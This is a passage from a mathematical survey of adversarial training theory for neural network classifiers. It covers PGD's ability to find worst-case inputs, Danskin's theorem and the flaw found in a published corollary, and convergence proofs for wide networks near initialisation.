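In practice the attack radius ρ is usually a fixed fraction r of the typical input norm. The theorems' thresholds on ρ depend only on the network, because the random weights don't depend on the data. Shrinking all the inputs therefore shrinks ρ until the theorems apply, even with r unchanged. They apply at small ρ because softplus is close to linear over a small enough region.

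Deng and colleagues illustrated this with two-dimensional inputs and 16 hidden units. At an input scale of 0.01, the loss had a single maximum even for r = 10, an alteration ten times as large as the input. At larger scales it had many local maxima unless r was small. They then took an untrained convolutional network with several layers and a randomly sampled MNIST digit, with the task of telling odd digits from even ones. They ran 1,000 steps towards the least damaging alteration, then 1,000 steps of PGD to raise the loss again. At scale 0.1, PGD easily escaped the low-loss region even for r = 10. At the largest scale it had difficulty escaping even for r = 0.001.

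Rescaling the inputs has been suggested as a way to help adversarial training. It may help early on, but dividing the inputs by ten and multiplying the hidden weights by ten leaves the function unchanged, so training can undo the benefit.

### One gradient step is enough to fool a random network

An attacker who only wants to change the label does not need to maximize the loss. On random networks, a very small gradient step is enough to change the label.

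The linear case shows how small the perturbation can be. If w points in a random direction, |w·x| is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d, so the distance from x to the decision boundary, |w·x|/‖w‖, is about ‖x‖/√d. This is 3.6% of the input's norm for d = 784 and 0.26% for a 224 × 224 colour image.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) showed that random ReLU networks are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations if each layer is much narrower than the previous one. The attack uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri et al., 2021) reduced the attack to one step and allowed much wider networks. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended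 the one-step result to any fixed depth. Each theorem holds for any fixed nonzero input, with high probability over the random weights.

| Result | Network | Attack | Size relative to ‖x‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth, shrinking layers | Gradient flow | 1/√d, up to logarithms |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, smooth activation, m less than exponential in d | One step | Order 1/√d |
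| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU, m from about d·log²d to exp(d^0.24) | One step | Order 1/√d |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth, narrowest layer at least a power of the log of the widest | One step | Order 1/√d, with a constant exponential in depth |

For smooth activations, the argument of Bubeck and colleagues needs only the sizes of the output, the gradient and the second derivative. If the input is scaled so that ‖x‖ = √d, then with high probability the output is at most of order 1, the gradient has length of order 1, and the second derivative has norm of order 1/√d up to logarithmic factors. Moving a distance t along the gradient changes the output by t times the gradient's length, with an error of about t²/√d. A constant t is enough to flip the output's sign, since the error over that distance is negligible when d is large.

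ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, so the proof instead bounds how many units switch on or off. A fixed perturbation of length R switches a given unit with probability at most about R√(2 log d / d), which is 13% for R = 1 and d = 784. For ReLU, the step can even go along Σ a_r w_r, a direction that does not depend on the input.

In their experiments with one hidden layer, a single step flipped all 10,000 sampled inputs once d and m were above 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way at larger sizes. These results are reassuring because some of the theory applies only to far larger networks. Bartlett and colleagues' proof assumes that the narrowest layer has width at least (Cℓ log d_max)^{240ℓ}, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width (counting the input) and C is a constant. Even with C = 1 and one hidden layer, a high-dimensional network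 would need more than 10^{780} input dimensions to meet this condition.

Depth eventually matters, because Bartlett and colleagues also prove that a random network whose depth grows polynomially with d can be almost constant and therefore have no adversarial examples. Later papers cover more kinds of networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that, for two-layer networks, the relative size of the alteration tends to zero as d and m grow, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies convolutional networks.

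The near-linearity behind these results also limits how far a local maximum can fall short of the worst input. Suppose that the gradient g changes by at most a fraction ε of its length over the allowed ball, and that the loss is monotonic in the score. At any local maximum on the sphere, g is parallel to δ, so δ is nearly parallel to the gradient at the original input. The local maximum therefore changes the score by at least (1 − 3ε)/(1 + ε) times as much as the worst input does, or 81% for ε = 0.05. For smooth activations, the bounds of Bubeck and colleagues make ε small whenever ρ is far below both √d and √m, up to logarithms. This argument allows much larger radii than the theorem of Deng and colleagues, but it guarantees only a nearly worst input, whereas their uniqueness result gives the exact one.

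Bubeck and colleagues' method also needs less width. Deng and colleagues use a central limit theorem to show that g is not too short. For these weights, the error term in their proof seems to require m above d^{7/2}, not the stated d^{5/2}. Bubeck and colleagues observe that the part of g perpendicular to x is exactly Gaussian once the values w_r·x are fixed, so they can bound its length without a central limit theorem.

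### Evidence from many restarts

Before these theorems, the case for trusting PGD was empirical. Mądry and colleagues took five examples from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each one until the loss levelled off. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers, on both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were near 90°. PGD was therefore finding many different maxima of about the same height, which is the basis of the conjecture about first-order attackers described earlier.

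Their accuracy figures show that restarts still matter somewhat. On MNIST with ρ = 0.3, the adversarially trained network classified 93.2% of test digits correctly under one run of 40-step PGD and 90.4% under 20 runs, so restarts found successful attacks that a single run missed on nearly 3% of the digits. With 20 runs of 100 steps each, accuracy fell to 89.3%.

A hundred thousand similar values are also weaker evidence than they seem. An experiment of this size has a reasonable chance of missing every start that leads to a much worse input if those starts make up less than about 0.003% of the ball.

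The cut network from earlier can make the chance far smaller. If its graph is a ring of 100 vertices, the network has 100 inputs and 200 ReLU units besides the constant. The largest possible sum is 200, which requires the signs to alternate around the ring. PGD with sign steps raises an input that exceeds both neighbours, lowers one that is below both, and leaves the others unchanged. It ends at a local maximum where the sum is 4 times the number of peaks (inputs that exceed both neighbours) in the random start. A random ring of 100 values has about 33 peaks, so the final sums cluster around 133 with a standard deviation of about 8. PGD reaches 200 only if the start already alternates between peaks and troughs, which has probability about 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

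With c = 199, the attacker can raise the score to +1 and flip the label, yet 100,000 restarts would give scores around −66 with no outliers. The best cut of a ring is obvious from the graph, so computational hardness doesn't explain this failure. Trained image classifiers may look nothing like this ring, but the clustering of restart values can't rule out a resemblance.

### From random to trained weights

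The positive theorems describe the start of training, and their assumptions stop holding as training proceeds. Deng and colleagues assume that |y − f| stays away from zero, but successful training drives it towards zero on the altered inputs. The gradient 2(f − y)g then shrinks, so PGD with a fixed step size slows down. The weights also stop looking like independent Gaussian draws.

Deng and colleagues saw some of this in a small experiment. They adversarially trained their convolutional network on 100 odd and 100 even digits at input scale 0.1. PGD escaped easily from the least damaging alterations after a few passes through the data, but escaping became significantly harder after many passes. The effect was stronger at larger input scales.

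There is some evidence that small alterations still work after ordinary training. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 neurons per hidden layer, to separate odd from even MNIST digits. They scaled the images to norm 28 and attacked 1,000 of them by gradient descent. For most images, the attack succeeded at a distance of a few units, the order of magnitude that the random-weight theory predicts. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear in general, but one-step attacks provably succeed on some networks whose weights move very little in training.

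Adversarial training can reduce this near-linearity, as in the collapses under FGSM training described earlier. Once the weights have adapted to the attack, neither the random-weight theorems nor finding a local maximum can certify the worst-case loss. Mianjy and Arora therefore need a different argument to guarantee the attack during training.

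## Whether the training step lowers the worst-case loss

Even if the attack found the worst input every time, the outer loop's weight updates might not lower the worst-case loss. Each update holds the altered input fixed, and a small enough step lowers the loss at that input. But the attacker can then switch to a different input, where the loss may be as high as before or higher.

### Danskin's theorem

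Put all the trainable weights into one vector θ, and write L(θ, δ) for the loss on one training example when the attacker adds δ to the input. The worst-case loss on that example is φ(θ) = max_δ L(θ, δ). Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives the rate at which φ changes when θ starts to move in a direction h:

φ'(θ; h) = max over δ in S*(θ) of h·∇_θ L(θ, δ).

Here S*(θ) is the set of maximisers, the alterations that attain the worst loss at θ. The theorem assumes that the allowed set is closed and bounded, and that ∇_θ L exists and is continuous in θ and δ. If there is only one maximiser δ*, the right-hand side is h·∇_θ L(θ, δ*), so φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient at the altered input. The maximiser may shift as the weights change, but this has no first-order effect on the loss.

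Mądry and colleagues go further and state as a corollary that a nonzero gradient at any maximiser gives a descent direction for φ. Their proof sets h to the gradient at the chosen maximiser. Danskin's formula then gives φ'(θ; h) ≥ ‖h‖² > 0, so φ rises along h, and they conclude that it falls along −h.

That last step is wrong, because Danskin's derivative is one-sided. The rate along −h is

φ'(θ; −h) = −min over δ in S*(θ) of h·∇_θ L(θ, δ),

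which is negative only if h has a positive inner product with the gradient at every maximiser. With two or more maximisers, φ can rise in both directions.

### A step that raises the loss

Take a linear classifier with weights θ = (θ₁, θ₂) and one training example x = (−1, 0) with label +1. The attacker may change the second coordinate by up to 2 in either direction. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the loss be minus the signed score. The two extreme alterations have weight gradients g₁ = (1, 2) and g₂ = (1, −2), and the worst-case loss is

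φ(θ) = max(g₁·θ, g₂·θ) = θ₁ + 2|θ₂|.

At θ = 0 both alterations give a loss of zero, so both are maximisers.

| Step from θ = 0 | Loss at first alteration | Loss at second alteration | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −η·g₁ | −5η | 3η | 3η |
| −η·g₂ | 3η | −5η | 3η |
| η·(−1, 0) | −η | −η | −η |

A step against either gradient raises the worst-case loss by 3η, however small η is, even though some other direction lowers it. The logistic loss would halve all the slopes at θ = 0 without changing their signs.

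Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, identified the error in the corollary. Cevher (2023), one of the co-authors, gives a simpler counterexample in the lecture slides *Mathematics of Data*. If L(θ, δ) = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, then the worst-case loss is φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but the resulting step moves θ to −η and raises the worst-case loss from 0 to η. This refutes the corollary, though θ = 0 is already the minimum, so no step could have lowered the loss.

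In the two-gradient example, the worst-case loss rises at the first step but recovers at the second. The step along −g₁ moves the weights to (−η, −2η), where only the second alteration maximises the loss. The next step, along −g₂, moves them to (−2η, 0), where the worst-case loss is −2η. Two steps along (−1, 0) would have reached the same point.

This recovery happens because φ is convex in this example. Suppose that some other weights θ̂ have a lower worst-case loss, and let g be the gradient at a maximiser for θ. Convexity gives g·(θ − θ̂) ≥ φ(θ) − φ(θ̂) > 0, so a small step along −g moves θ closer to θ̂ even if it raises φ. The regret argument for wide networks in the next section also doesn't require the training step to lower the worst-case loss.

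The recovery depends on modest steps. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove that training may fail to converge, even for a linear classifier, when the attacker and the classifier take turns giving their best response to each other. This can happen even though the game has a unique pure equilibrium in which the classifier is robust.

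### Combining several attacks

Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), uses several maximisers at once. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which applied DDi to text classifiers, sets out the procedure:

1. Run PGD from M different starting points to get M altered versions of each example in the batch.
2. Compute M weight gradients, each averaged over the batch.
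3. Find the weighted average of these gradients, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, that has the smallest norm.
4. Step against that average, after scaling it to length 1.

The shortest average g has an inner product of at least ‖g‖² with each of the M gradients; otherwise, shifting some weight to any gradient with a smaller inner product would make the average shorter. So when g is nonzero, a small step along −g lowers the loss at all M attacks. In the example, the shortest average of (1, 2) and (1, −2) is (1, 0), which gives the good direction from the table. For |θ| at zero, the shortest average of 1 and −1 is 0, so no descent direction exists.

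Finding a descent direction is harder for a batch. If each of 100 examples has two maximisers, Danskin's formula for the average loss involves 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of maximisers, and DDi uses only M of them. It is therefore guaranteed to find a descent direction only under extra conditions on the sampled attacks.

Latorre and colleagues trained networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations using statistics of the current batch) on CIFAR-10. They found that robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and that training was more stable. Ordinary PGD training still worked better for networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, a result they say current theory cannot explain. Cevher remarks in slides that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

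The text experiments are less favourable to DDi. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* reports that a DDi-trained classifier of film reviews kept 61% accuracy under a word-substitution attack. But the step scaling had made the model extremely overconfident, which hid the signal that attacks use to choose substitutions. When the attack chose them using a copy of the model with corrected confidence, accuracy fell to 23%, against 21% for a model trained without attacks but with the same scaling. Running PGD for five steps instead of three during training raised accuracy under the corrected attack to about 31%. Using five maximisers instead of three brought no further gain, so the quality of each attack seems to have mattered more than the number of attacks.

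### When one maximiser is enough

A small step against one gradient also lowers the loss at the other point if the inner product of the two gradients is positive, and raises it if the inner product is negative. In the example, g₁·g₂ = −3, so a small step against either gradient raises the loss at the other point. The thesis *Robust Optimization for Adversarial Deep Learning* uses cosine similarities, which have the same sign as the inner products, to explain why adversarial training succeeds without Danskin's guarantee.

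For a two-layer network with the logistic loss and only the hidden weights trained, this inner product has a simple form. Let x' and x'' be two altered versions of the same training example. The inner product of their weight gradients is

p'p'' · (x'·x'') · Σ_r a_r² σ'(w_r·x') σ'(w_r·x''),

where p' and p'' are positive numbers that depend on the two scores. With softplus, every σ' is positive, so the sign is that of x'·x''. Under an ℓ2 attack, x'·x'' is positive for every allowed pair if ρ is below ‖x‖/√2, or about 71% of the input's norm. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, it can never be negative. Within such limits, a small step against the gradient at any allowed alteration lowers the worst-case loss on that example, even if the alteration is far from the worst one. The earlier counterexample escapes this argument because its attack radius is twice the norm of the input.

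The problem returns when gradients are averaged over training examples. For example, a linear classifier might be trained on (1, 0, 10) and (1, 0, −10), both with label +1, while the attacker can again change the second coordinate by up to 2. Any two altered versions of one example have an inner product of at least 97. But the third coordinates cancel in the average. If the attacker moves both examples the same way, the average gradient at zero weights is −(1, 2, 0) or −(1, −2, 0), depending on the direction. These two gradients have an inner product of −3, so a training step can again raise the worst-case loss by 3η. Similar cancellation happens whenever training approaches a point where the average gradient is small.

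### Why the worst-case loss has kinks

A maximum of smooth functions is usually not smooth. Each function g_i·θ in the first example is linear, but their maximum has a kink at θ₂ = 0, where the attacker switches from one alteration to the other. Replacing ReLU with softplus therefore does not make the worst-case loss smooth.

Exact kinks are rare. Under Danskin's assumptions, φ has an ordinary gradient at almost every θ, and wherever it does, all the maximisers have the same weight gradient. The corollary of Mądry and colleagues thus holds at almost every point. (They made a similar argument about the kinks of ReLU units, but not about ties between alterations.)

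Training takes steps of a fixed size, though, so a kink can stop a step from lowering the loss even when the weights start away from it. Start at θ = (0, s) with s > 0. The first alteration is now the only maximiser, so −g₁ is a descent direction. Yet a step of size η lowers the worst-case loss only if η < 4s/3, and longer steps overshoot the kink. The safe step size therefore shrinks to zero as s does, whereas a loss whose gradient changes at a bounded rate has one step size that is safe everywhere. Minimising a maximum also tends to push the weights towards kinks, because lowering the highest of several losses eventually brings it level with the next. The oscillating weights in Feng and Paudice's hard dataset do this in very many coordinates at once.

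Some evidence suggests that near-ties occur in real networks. Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, shows that PGD runs from different starting points end at clearly separated alterations with similar losses, as in the restart experiment of Mądry and colleagues. Similar losses do not prove an exact tie, but an approximate attack can go wrong without one.

### Approximate attacks

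Suppose the attack at θ = (0, s) returns the second alteration instead of the first. The second alteration's loss is only 4s below the maximum, but a step along −g₂ raises the worst-case loss by 3η for every step size η. With s = 0.001, the attack is within 0.004 of the maximum and still gives an ascent direction. Unlike the failure at exact ties, this one occurs throughout a strip of weights around the kink.

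An inexact attack can also stop training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example with a single ReLU neuron in which a suboptimal perturbation produces a zero gradient. The same happens with the loss max(θx', 0) when θ = 1 and x' can range from −1 to 1. The gradient with respect to θ is 1 at the worst-case input, x' = 1, but zero at any negative x'.

Mądry and colleagues knew that PGD finds only local maxima, so they suggested restricting the allowed set to a region S' in which the local maximum is global and applying Danskin's theorem there. This shows progress against an attacker confined to S'. But S' depends on where the attack happened to stop, so it can change at every step, and the loss outside it can rise. They also report that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training, but this too measures the attack loss rather than the worst-case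 loss.

*Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of Danskin's theorem for approximate maximisers. The proof uses whole sets of approximate maximisers, so it does not justify using just one. A convergence theorem based on the gradient of φ needs a further assumption that keeps the approximate maximisers close together.

### Making the inner problem concave

Strong concavity is such an assumption. It means the inner objective curves downward at a rate of at least some μ > 0 in every direction, so it has only one maximiser and every near-maximiser is close to it.

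Sinha and colleagues, whose hardness result came up earlier, obtain strong concavity by replacing the fixed radius with a penalty on distance:

φ_λ(θ) = max over x' of { loss(θ, x') − (λ/2)·‖x' − x‖² }.

This corresponds to an attacker who may shift the whole data distribution, with a limit on the average squared distance moved rather than on the distance for each example. Three constants describe how smooth the loss is. A bounds how fast its weight gradient changes with the weights, B bounds how fast its input gradient changes with the input, and C bounds how fast each gradient changes with the other variable.

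If λ > B, the penalty outweighs any upward curvature of the loss, and the inner problem is strongly concave with μ = λ − B. Gradient ascent then converges quickly to the unique maximiser. When the weights move by a distance t, the maximiser moves by at most Ct/(λ − B). Danskin's theorem then implies that φ_λ is differentiable, and its gradient changes at a rate of at most A + C²/(λ − B).

The penalty limits the gradient error caused by an approximate attack. If the attack's penalised loss is within κ of the maximum, the attack is within √(2κ/(λ − B)) of the maximiser, so the squared error in the weight gradient is at most 2C²κ/(λ − B). For stochastic gradient descent, Sinha and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient norm of the penalised objective falls as 1/√T over T steps, down to a floor proportional to this error bound. The gradient norm falls only as T^{−1/4}, so reducing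 it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps.

Requiring λ > B restricts the attack to small alterations. At the maximiser, the distance ‖x' − x‖ equals the norm of the input gradient divided by λ, so a large λ keeps the attack close to the original input. For a fixed ℓ2 radius ρ, the ordinary worst-case loss is at most φ_λ + λρ²/2. For a linear classifier with logistic loss, B can be as large as ‖w‖²/4. The term λρ²/2 then exceeds ρ²‖w‖²/8, and it stays below log 2 only if ρ‖w‖, the furthest the attacker can shift the score, is less than about 2.35. Otherwise the bound cannot rule out misclassification, even when φ_λ is zero. If the weights keep growing while the radius is fixed, the bound eventually becomes useless. In a two-layer network, B also grows with the weights, so a λ that is large enough at the start may be too small later.

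The theorem does not cover ReLU networks because their input gradients are discontinuous. A different remedy uses the Moreau envelope to smooth φ itself over the weights, and the later section on errors on new data uses it too.

### Measuring how far the attack has converged

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, keep the fixed radius and measure the quality of each attack. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the altered input x'. Their first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is

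c(x') = max over allowed x'' of (x'' − x')·g.

It measures how much more the attacker could raise the loss by moving within the allowed set if the loss were linear around x'. For ℓ∞ attacks, it equals ρ‖g‖₁ − (x' − x)·g, which takes one gradient to compute. It is never negative, and is zero exactly when no allowed move raises the loss to first order.

Their convergence theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and strongly concave over the allowed inputs. If every attack during training has c ≤ c₀, then x' is within √(c₀/μ) of the true maximiser because of strong concavity. The squared error in the weight gradient is then at most C²c₀/μ. As in the theorem of Sinha and colleagues, the average squared gradient norm of the worst-case loss falls like 1/√T, down to a floor proportional to this squared error.

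Without the penalty, however, the concavity assumption almost never holds for the models in this field. The logistic loss of a linear classifier is convex in the input and constant in directions perpendicular to w. A ReLU network is linear in the input wherever no unit switches on or off, so its logistic loss is convex in each such region. Replacing ReLU with softplus does not make the assumption hold if the network has fewer hidden units than input dimensions, because the score is then constant in some directions.

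Outside the theorem's assumptions, c can reach its best value, zero, even when the attack is useless. In the four-unit network from the first section, PGD stops at x' = 1, where c is exactly zero, although the loss is far higher at x' = −1.

The criterion has still been useful in practice. Wang and colleagues found that well-converged attacks are unnecessary early in training and can reduce final robustness. They proposed starting with poorly converged attacks and requiring smaller values of c as training proceeds, which improved robustness in their experiments.

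### Why a stationary point need not be robust

Both theorems guarantee a small gradient but don't bound the loss. For example, suppose the single ReLU unit from the first section is stuck at a negative weight. If the attack radius is below 1, the unit stays off for every allowed input. All alterations then give the same loss, so the attack is exact. Training has also converged, but the worst-case loss is still log 2.

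A network may also reach the lowest worst-case loss its architecture allows and still not be robust. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every input, although ordinary training produced accurate classifiers with the same architecture. They attributed this to a lack of capacity. The collapse alone does not show whether better weights existed that training failed to find.

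## Wide networks that stay near their starting weights

One kind of proof for very wide networks relies on the near-initialisation regime, also called lazy training or the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, in which the weights move so little during training that the network's output is almost a linear function of them. The loss is then almost convex in the weights, so a standard argument from online learning, the theory of repeated decisions under changing losses, bounds the average attack loss over the whole run. No individual training step has to lower the worst-case loss for this argument to work.

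### Why width makes a network almost linear

Take a two-layer network with a smooth activation, scaled as in Gao and colleagues:

f_W(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x), with a_r = ±1 and ‖x‖ = 1.

The starting weights are standard Gaussian. If each w_r moves by Δ_r, a Taylor expansion gives

f_{W+Δ}(x) = f_W(x) + (1/√m) Σ_r a_r σ'(w_r·x)(Δ_r·x) + error,

|error| ≤ C‖Δ‖²/(2√m),

where C is the largest value of |σ''| and ‖Δ‖² is the sum of all the ‖Δ_r‖². The middle term is linear in Δ. It can be of the same order as ‖Δ‖ at any width, because many small changes add up when their signs agree. The error shrinks like 1/√m.

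For softplus, C is 1/4. With 10,000 hidden units and ‖Δ‖ = 10, the linear term can change the output by about 5.4, while the error is at most 0.125. A typical unit's weight vector then moves by only 0.1, compared with a starting length of about 28 for 28 × 28 images.

This calculation depends on measuring the movement by its total length. If every unit moves by a fixed distance s, then ‖Δ‖² = ms² and the error bound is Cs²√m/2, which grows with width. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, calculates that the error itself grows this way, not just the bound. So width reduces the error only if each unit moves less as the number of units increases.

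The network is still nonlinear in its input, so the attack, which searches over inputs, can still get stuck at a poor local maximum.

### ReLU units that switch on or off

ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, so Zhang and colleagues count switching units instead. In their network, the starting weights and biases have variance 1/m, the output weights are ±m^{−1/3}, and every input has norm 1 and a last coordinate of 1/2. Training changes only the hidden weights. The linearised network, which they call a pseudo-network, is

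g_W(x) = Σ_r a_r · (w_r − w_r⁰)·x · 1{ w_r⁰·x + b_r ≥ 0 }.

Here w_r⁰ is the starting value of w_r, and the last factor is 1 if unit r was on at the start for input x and 0 if it was off. Because this factor stays fixed as W changes, g is linear in W for any given x. The real network f differs from g because it also includes the starting output and its units can turn on or off as W changes.

Suppose no unit's weight vector moves by more than R/m^{2/3}. For a given input, the starting value w_r⁰·x + b_r is Gaussian with standard deviation √(2/m). A unit can switch only if this value is within R/m^{2/3} of zero, and about 0.56R/m^{1/6} of the units, as a fraction, meet this condition. Each unit that switches adds an error of at most m^{−1/3} · R/m^{2/3} = R/m. The total error from switching is therefore at most about 0.56R²/m^{1/6}, while g can be as large as R. The count of units that can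 switch depends on the starting weights but not on W, so the bound holds for every W in the neighbourhood, including weights that training reaches after many attacks.

Because the error shrinks only with the sixth root of the width, an error of 0.01 requires about 30 billion hidden units when R = 1. This slow rate comes from the scaling, not from ReLU. Small output weights keep the starting output small, but each unit then has to move further, relative to its starting weights, to have the same effect. Gao and colleagues avoid this by creating the units in pairs with equal hidden weights and opposite output weights, so the starting output is exactly zero. With these pairs and 1/√m scaling, the same count for ReLU gives an error of order R²/√m.

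### Every allowed input at once

In ordinary training, the n inputs are fixed before the random starting weights are drawn, so a proof only has to show that f and g agree at those inputs. Adversarial inputs depend on the weights, so an attack could produce a rare input where the approximation fails. f and g must therefore agree at every allowed input at once. With a smooth activation they do, because the Taylor bound above holds for every x of norm 1. With ReLU, the number of switching units is random, and there are infinitely many inputs to check.

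Zhang and colleagues first check the approximation on a finite net of inputs, chosen so that every allowed input is within 1/m of a net point. Such a net has about exp(O(d log m)) points. If the approximation fails at a given point with probability p, it fails somewhere on the net with probability at most p times the number of points.

Earlier work had values of p that were too large for this. With p = exp(−log² m), for example, the product is small only if log m exceeds d, up to constants. For d = 784 the width would have to be about 10³⁴⁰. Zhang and colleagues prove that p is at most exp(−Ω(m^{1/3})), which outweighs the number of points once m^{1/3} exceeds a constant times d log m. If that constant is 1, a width of about 10¹³ is enough for d = 784. (They write the condition as m ≥ cd³, leaving out the logarithm.)

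The exponent 1/3 comes from the starting output, which is a sum of m terms with random signs and has typical size m^{−1/3}. The proof requires only that this output stay below m^{−1/6}, which is m^{1/6} times its typical size. The probability that such a sum exceeds k times its typical size falls like exp(−Ω(k²)), so setting k = m^{1/6} gives exp(−Ω(m^{1/3})). The switching count has a much smaller failure probability, exp(−Ω(m^{5/6})).

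It remains to cover the gaps in the net. Moving an input by 1/m changes f slightly. It can also make g jump, since g depends on which units were on at the start, but at most about √m units switch, and each is worth at most R/m. The resulting theorem is that, for m above some polynomial in d and with probability at least 1 − exp(−Ω(m^{1/3})),

|f_W(x) − g_W(x)| ≤ O(R²/m^{1/6})

for all allowed inputs x and all W in which no unit has moved by more than R/m^{2/3}.

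### The attack as an opponent

Gao and colleagues were the first to treat adversarial training as online learning. In round t the network has weights W_t, and the attack answers with altered inputs x'_i. Those inputs define a loss for that round,

L_t(W) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f_W(x'_i), y_i),

and training takes one gradient step on it. The next round brings new inputs and hence a new loss.

Suppose for now that f is exactly linear in W. Then if ℓ is convex in the output, every L_t is convex in W. Let W* be any fixed reference weights, let g_t be the gradient of L_t at W_t, and let G be an upper bound on the length of every g_t.

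1. The update is W_{t+1} = W_t − ηg_t. Expanding the squared distance to W* gives

   ‖W_{t+1} − W*‖² = ‖W_t − W*‖² − 2η g_t·(W_t − W*) + η²‖g_t‖².

2. By convexity, g_t·(W_t − W*) ≥ L_t(W_t) − L_t(W*). Substituting this and rearranging gives

   L_t(W_t) − L_t(W*) ≤ ( ‖W_t − W*‖² − ‖W_{t+1} − W*‖² )/(2η) + ηG²/2.

3. In the sum over t = 0, ..., T−1, all the intermediate distances cancel. Dropping the last distance, which enters with a minus sign, and dividing by T gives

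   (1/T) Σ_t [ L_t(W_t) − L_t(W*) ] ≤ ‖W_0 − W*‖²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

The left-hand side is the average regret, meaning how much worse the changing weights did than W* would have done on the same sequence of losses.

4. L_t(W_t) is the attack loss of W_t, since the attack chose these inputs against W_t. L_t(W*) is the loss of W* on the same inputs. They are all allowed inputs, so it cannot exceed the worst-case loss of W*. Therefore

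   average attack loss of W_0, ..., W_{T−1} ≤ worst-case loss of W* + ‖W_0 − W*‖²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

If W* is at distance D from the start, the best step size is D/(G√T), and the last two terms add up to DG/√T. For D = 10 and G = 1, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes 10,000 steps with η = 0.1, and halving the gap takes four times as many steps.

The proof never compares the loss in one round with the loss in the next, so it holds even if the attack loss jumps when the weights change slightly, or a step raises the worst-case loss. In the two-gradient example from the previous section, if the weights start at zero, η = 0.1, and the attack picks the first alteration when there is a tie, every other step raises the worst-case loss by 0.3. Over 20 steps, the attack loss still averages −0.75, which is below the bound of −0.5 obtained with reference weights (−1, 0).

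Ordinary training has guarantees of faster convergence. Zhu proves one for squared loss and gradient flow, for networks with smooth bounded activations such as tanh, and checks it in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The sum of squared errors falls at least as fast as e^{−λt/2}, where λ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of an n × n matrix. The entries of this matrix are the expected inner products between the network's weight gradients at pairs of training inputs, computed at the starting weights. The matrix barely changes while the weights stay near the start, so the n errors shrink together. In adversarial training, the attack replaces the inputs at every step, so there is no fixed set of errors to track. The regret argument doesn't give an exponential rate, but it requires no condition on eigenvalues.

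### The two convergence theorems

A real network is only nearly linear, so a proof must add the approximation errors to the regret bound. It must also show that the weights stay in the region where these errors are small during training.

Gao and colleagues do this for smooth activations. Their theorem assumes a convex, smooth loss with bounded slope, paired units, and inputs that stay on the unit sphere after the attack. Zhang and colleagues do the same for ReLU, assuming a convex loss whose slope is at most 1. In both cases, the reference W* can be any set of weights within a distance set by R, and the result holds with high probability for any attack that stays within the radius.

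| | Gao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Smooth | ReLU |
| Allowed reference W* | Total distance from the start at most R | Each unit within R/m^{2/3} of its start |
| Width m | Order R⁴/ε² | Polynomial in n, d, R and 1/ε |
| Step size η | Order ε | Order ε/m^{1/3} |
| Steps T | Order √m/η | Order R²/ε² |
| Attack loss within ε of W*'s worst-case loss | At the best step | On average over the steps |

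For R = 10 and ε = 0.1, the smooth theorem requires about a million hidden units and 10,000 steps if all the constants are 1. The number of steps in the theorem grows with the width, but a corollary in the same paper replaces that number with R²/(εη), which doesn't grow with the width.

For two-layer networks, Gao and colleagues don't need to force the weights to stay near the start, though their theorem for deeper ReLU networks adds a projection step that pulls the weights back. While the attack loss is more than ε above the worst-case loss of W*, each step moves the weights closer to W*, except for a small effect of the curvature, which can multiply the squared distance to W* by at most about e ≈ 2.72 over the whole run. That distance is at most R at the beginning. To get further than 3R from the start, the weights would have to be at least 2R from W*, making the squared distance at least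 4R². The curvature can't increase it that much, so the weights stay within 3R of the start at least until the attack loss comes within ε of the worst-case loss of W*.

For ReLU, Zhang and colleagues bound the movement directly. The gradient for one unit is never longer than its output weight, m^{−1/3}, so over T steps a unit moves by at most

ηT/m^{1/3} = R²/(ε m^{2/3}), up to constants.

The proof requires this movement to be below m^{−5/8}. The two exponents differ by only 1/24, so the width must be at least (R²/ε)²⁴. For R = 1 and ε = 0.1 that is 10²⁴ hidden units, and doubling R multiplies the required width by about 3 × 10¹⁴. Much of this width comes from the choice of threshold. Replacing m^{−5/8} with the actual movement gives R²⁴/ε¹⁸, or 10¹⁸ units in the same case.

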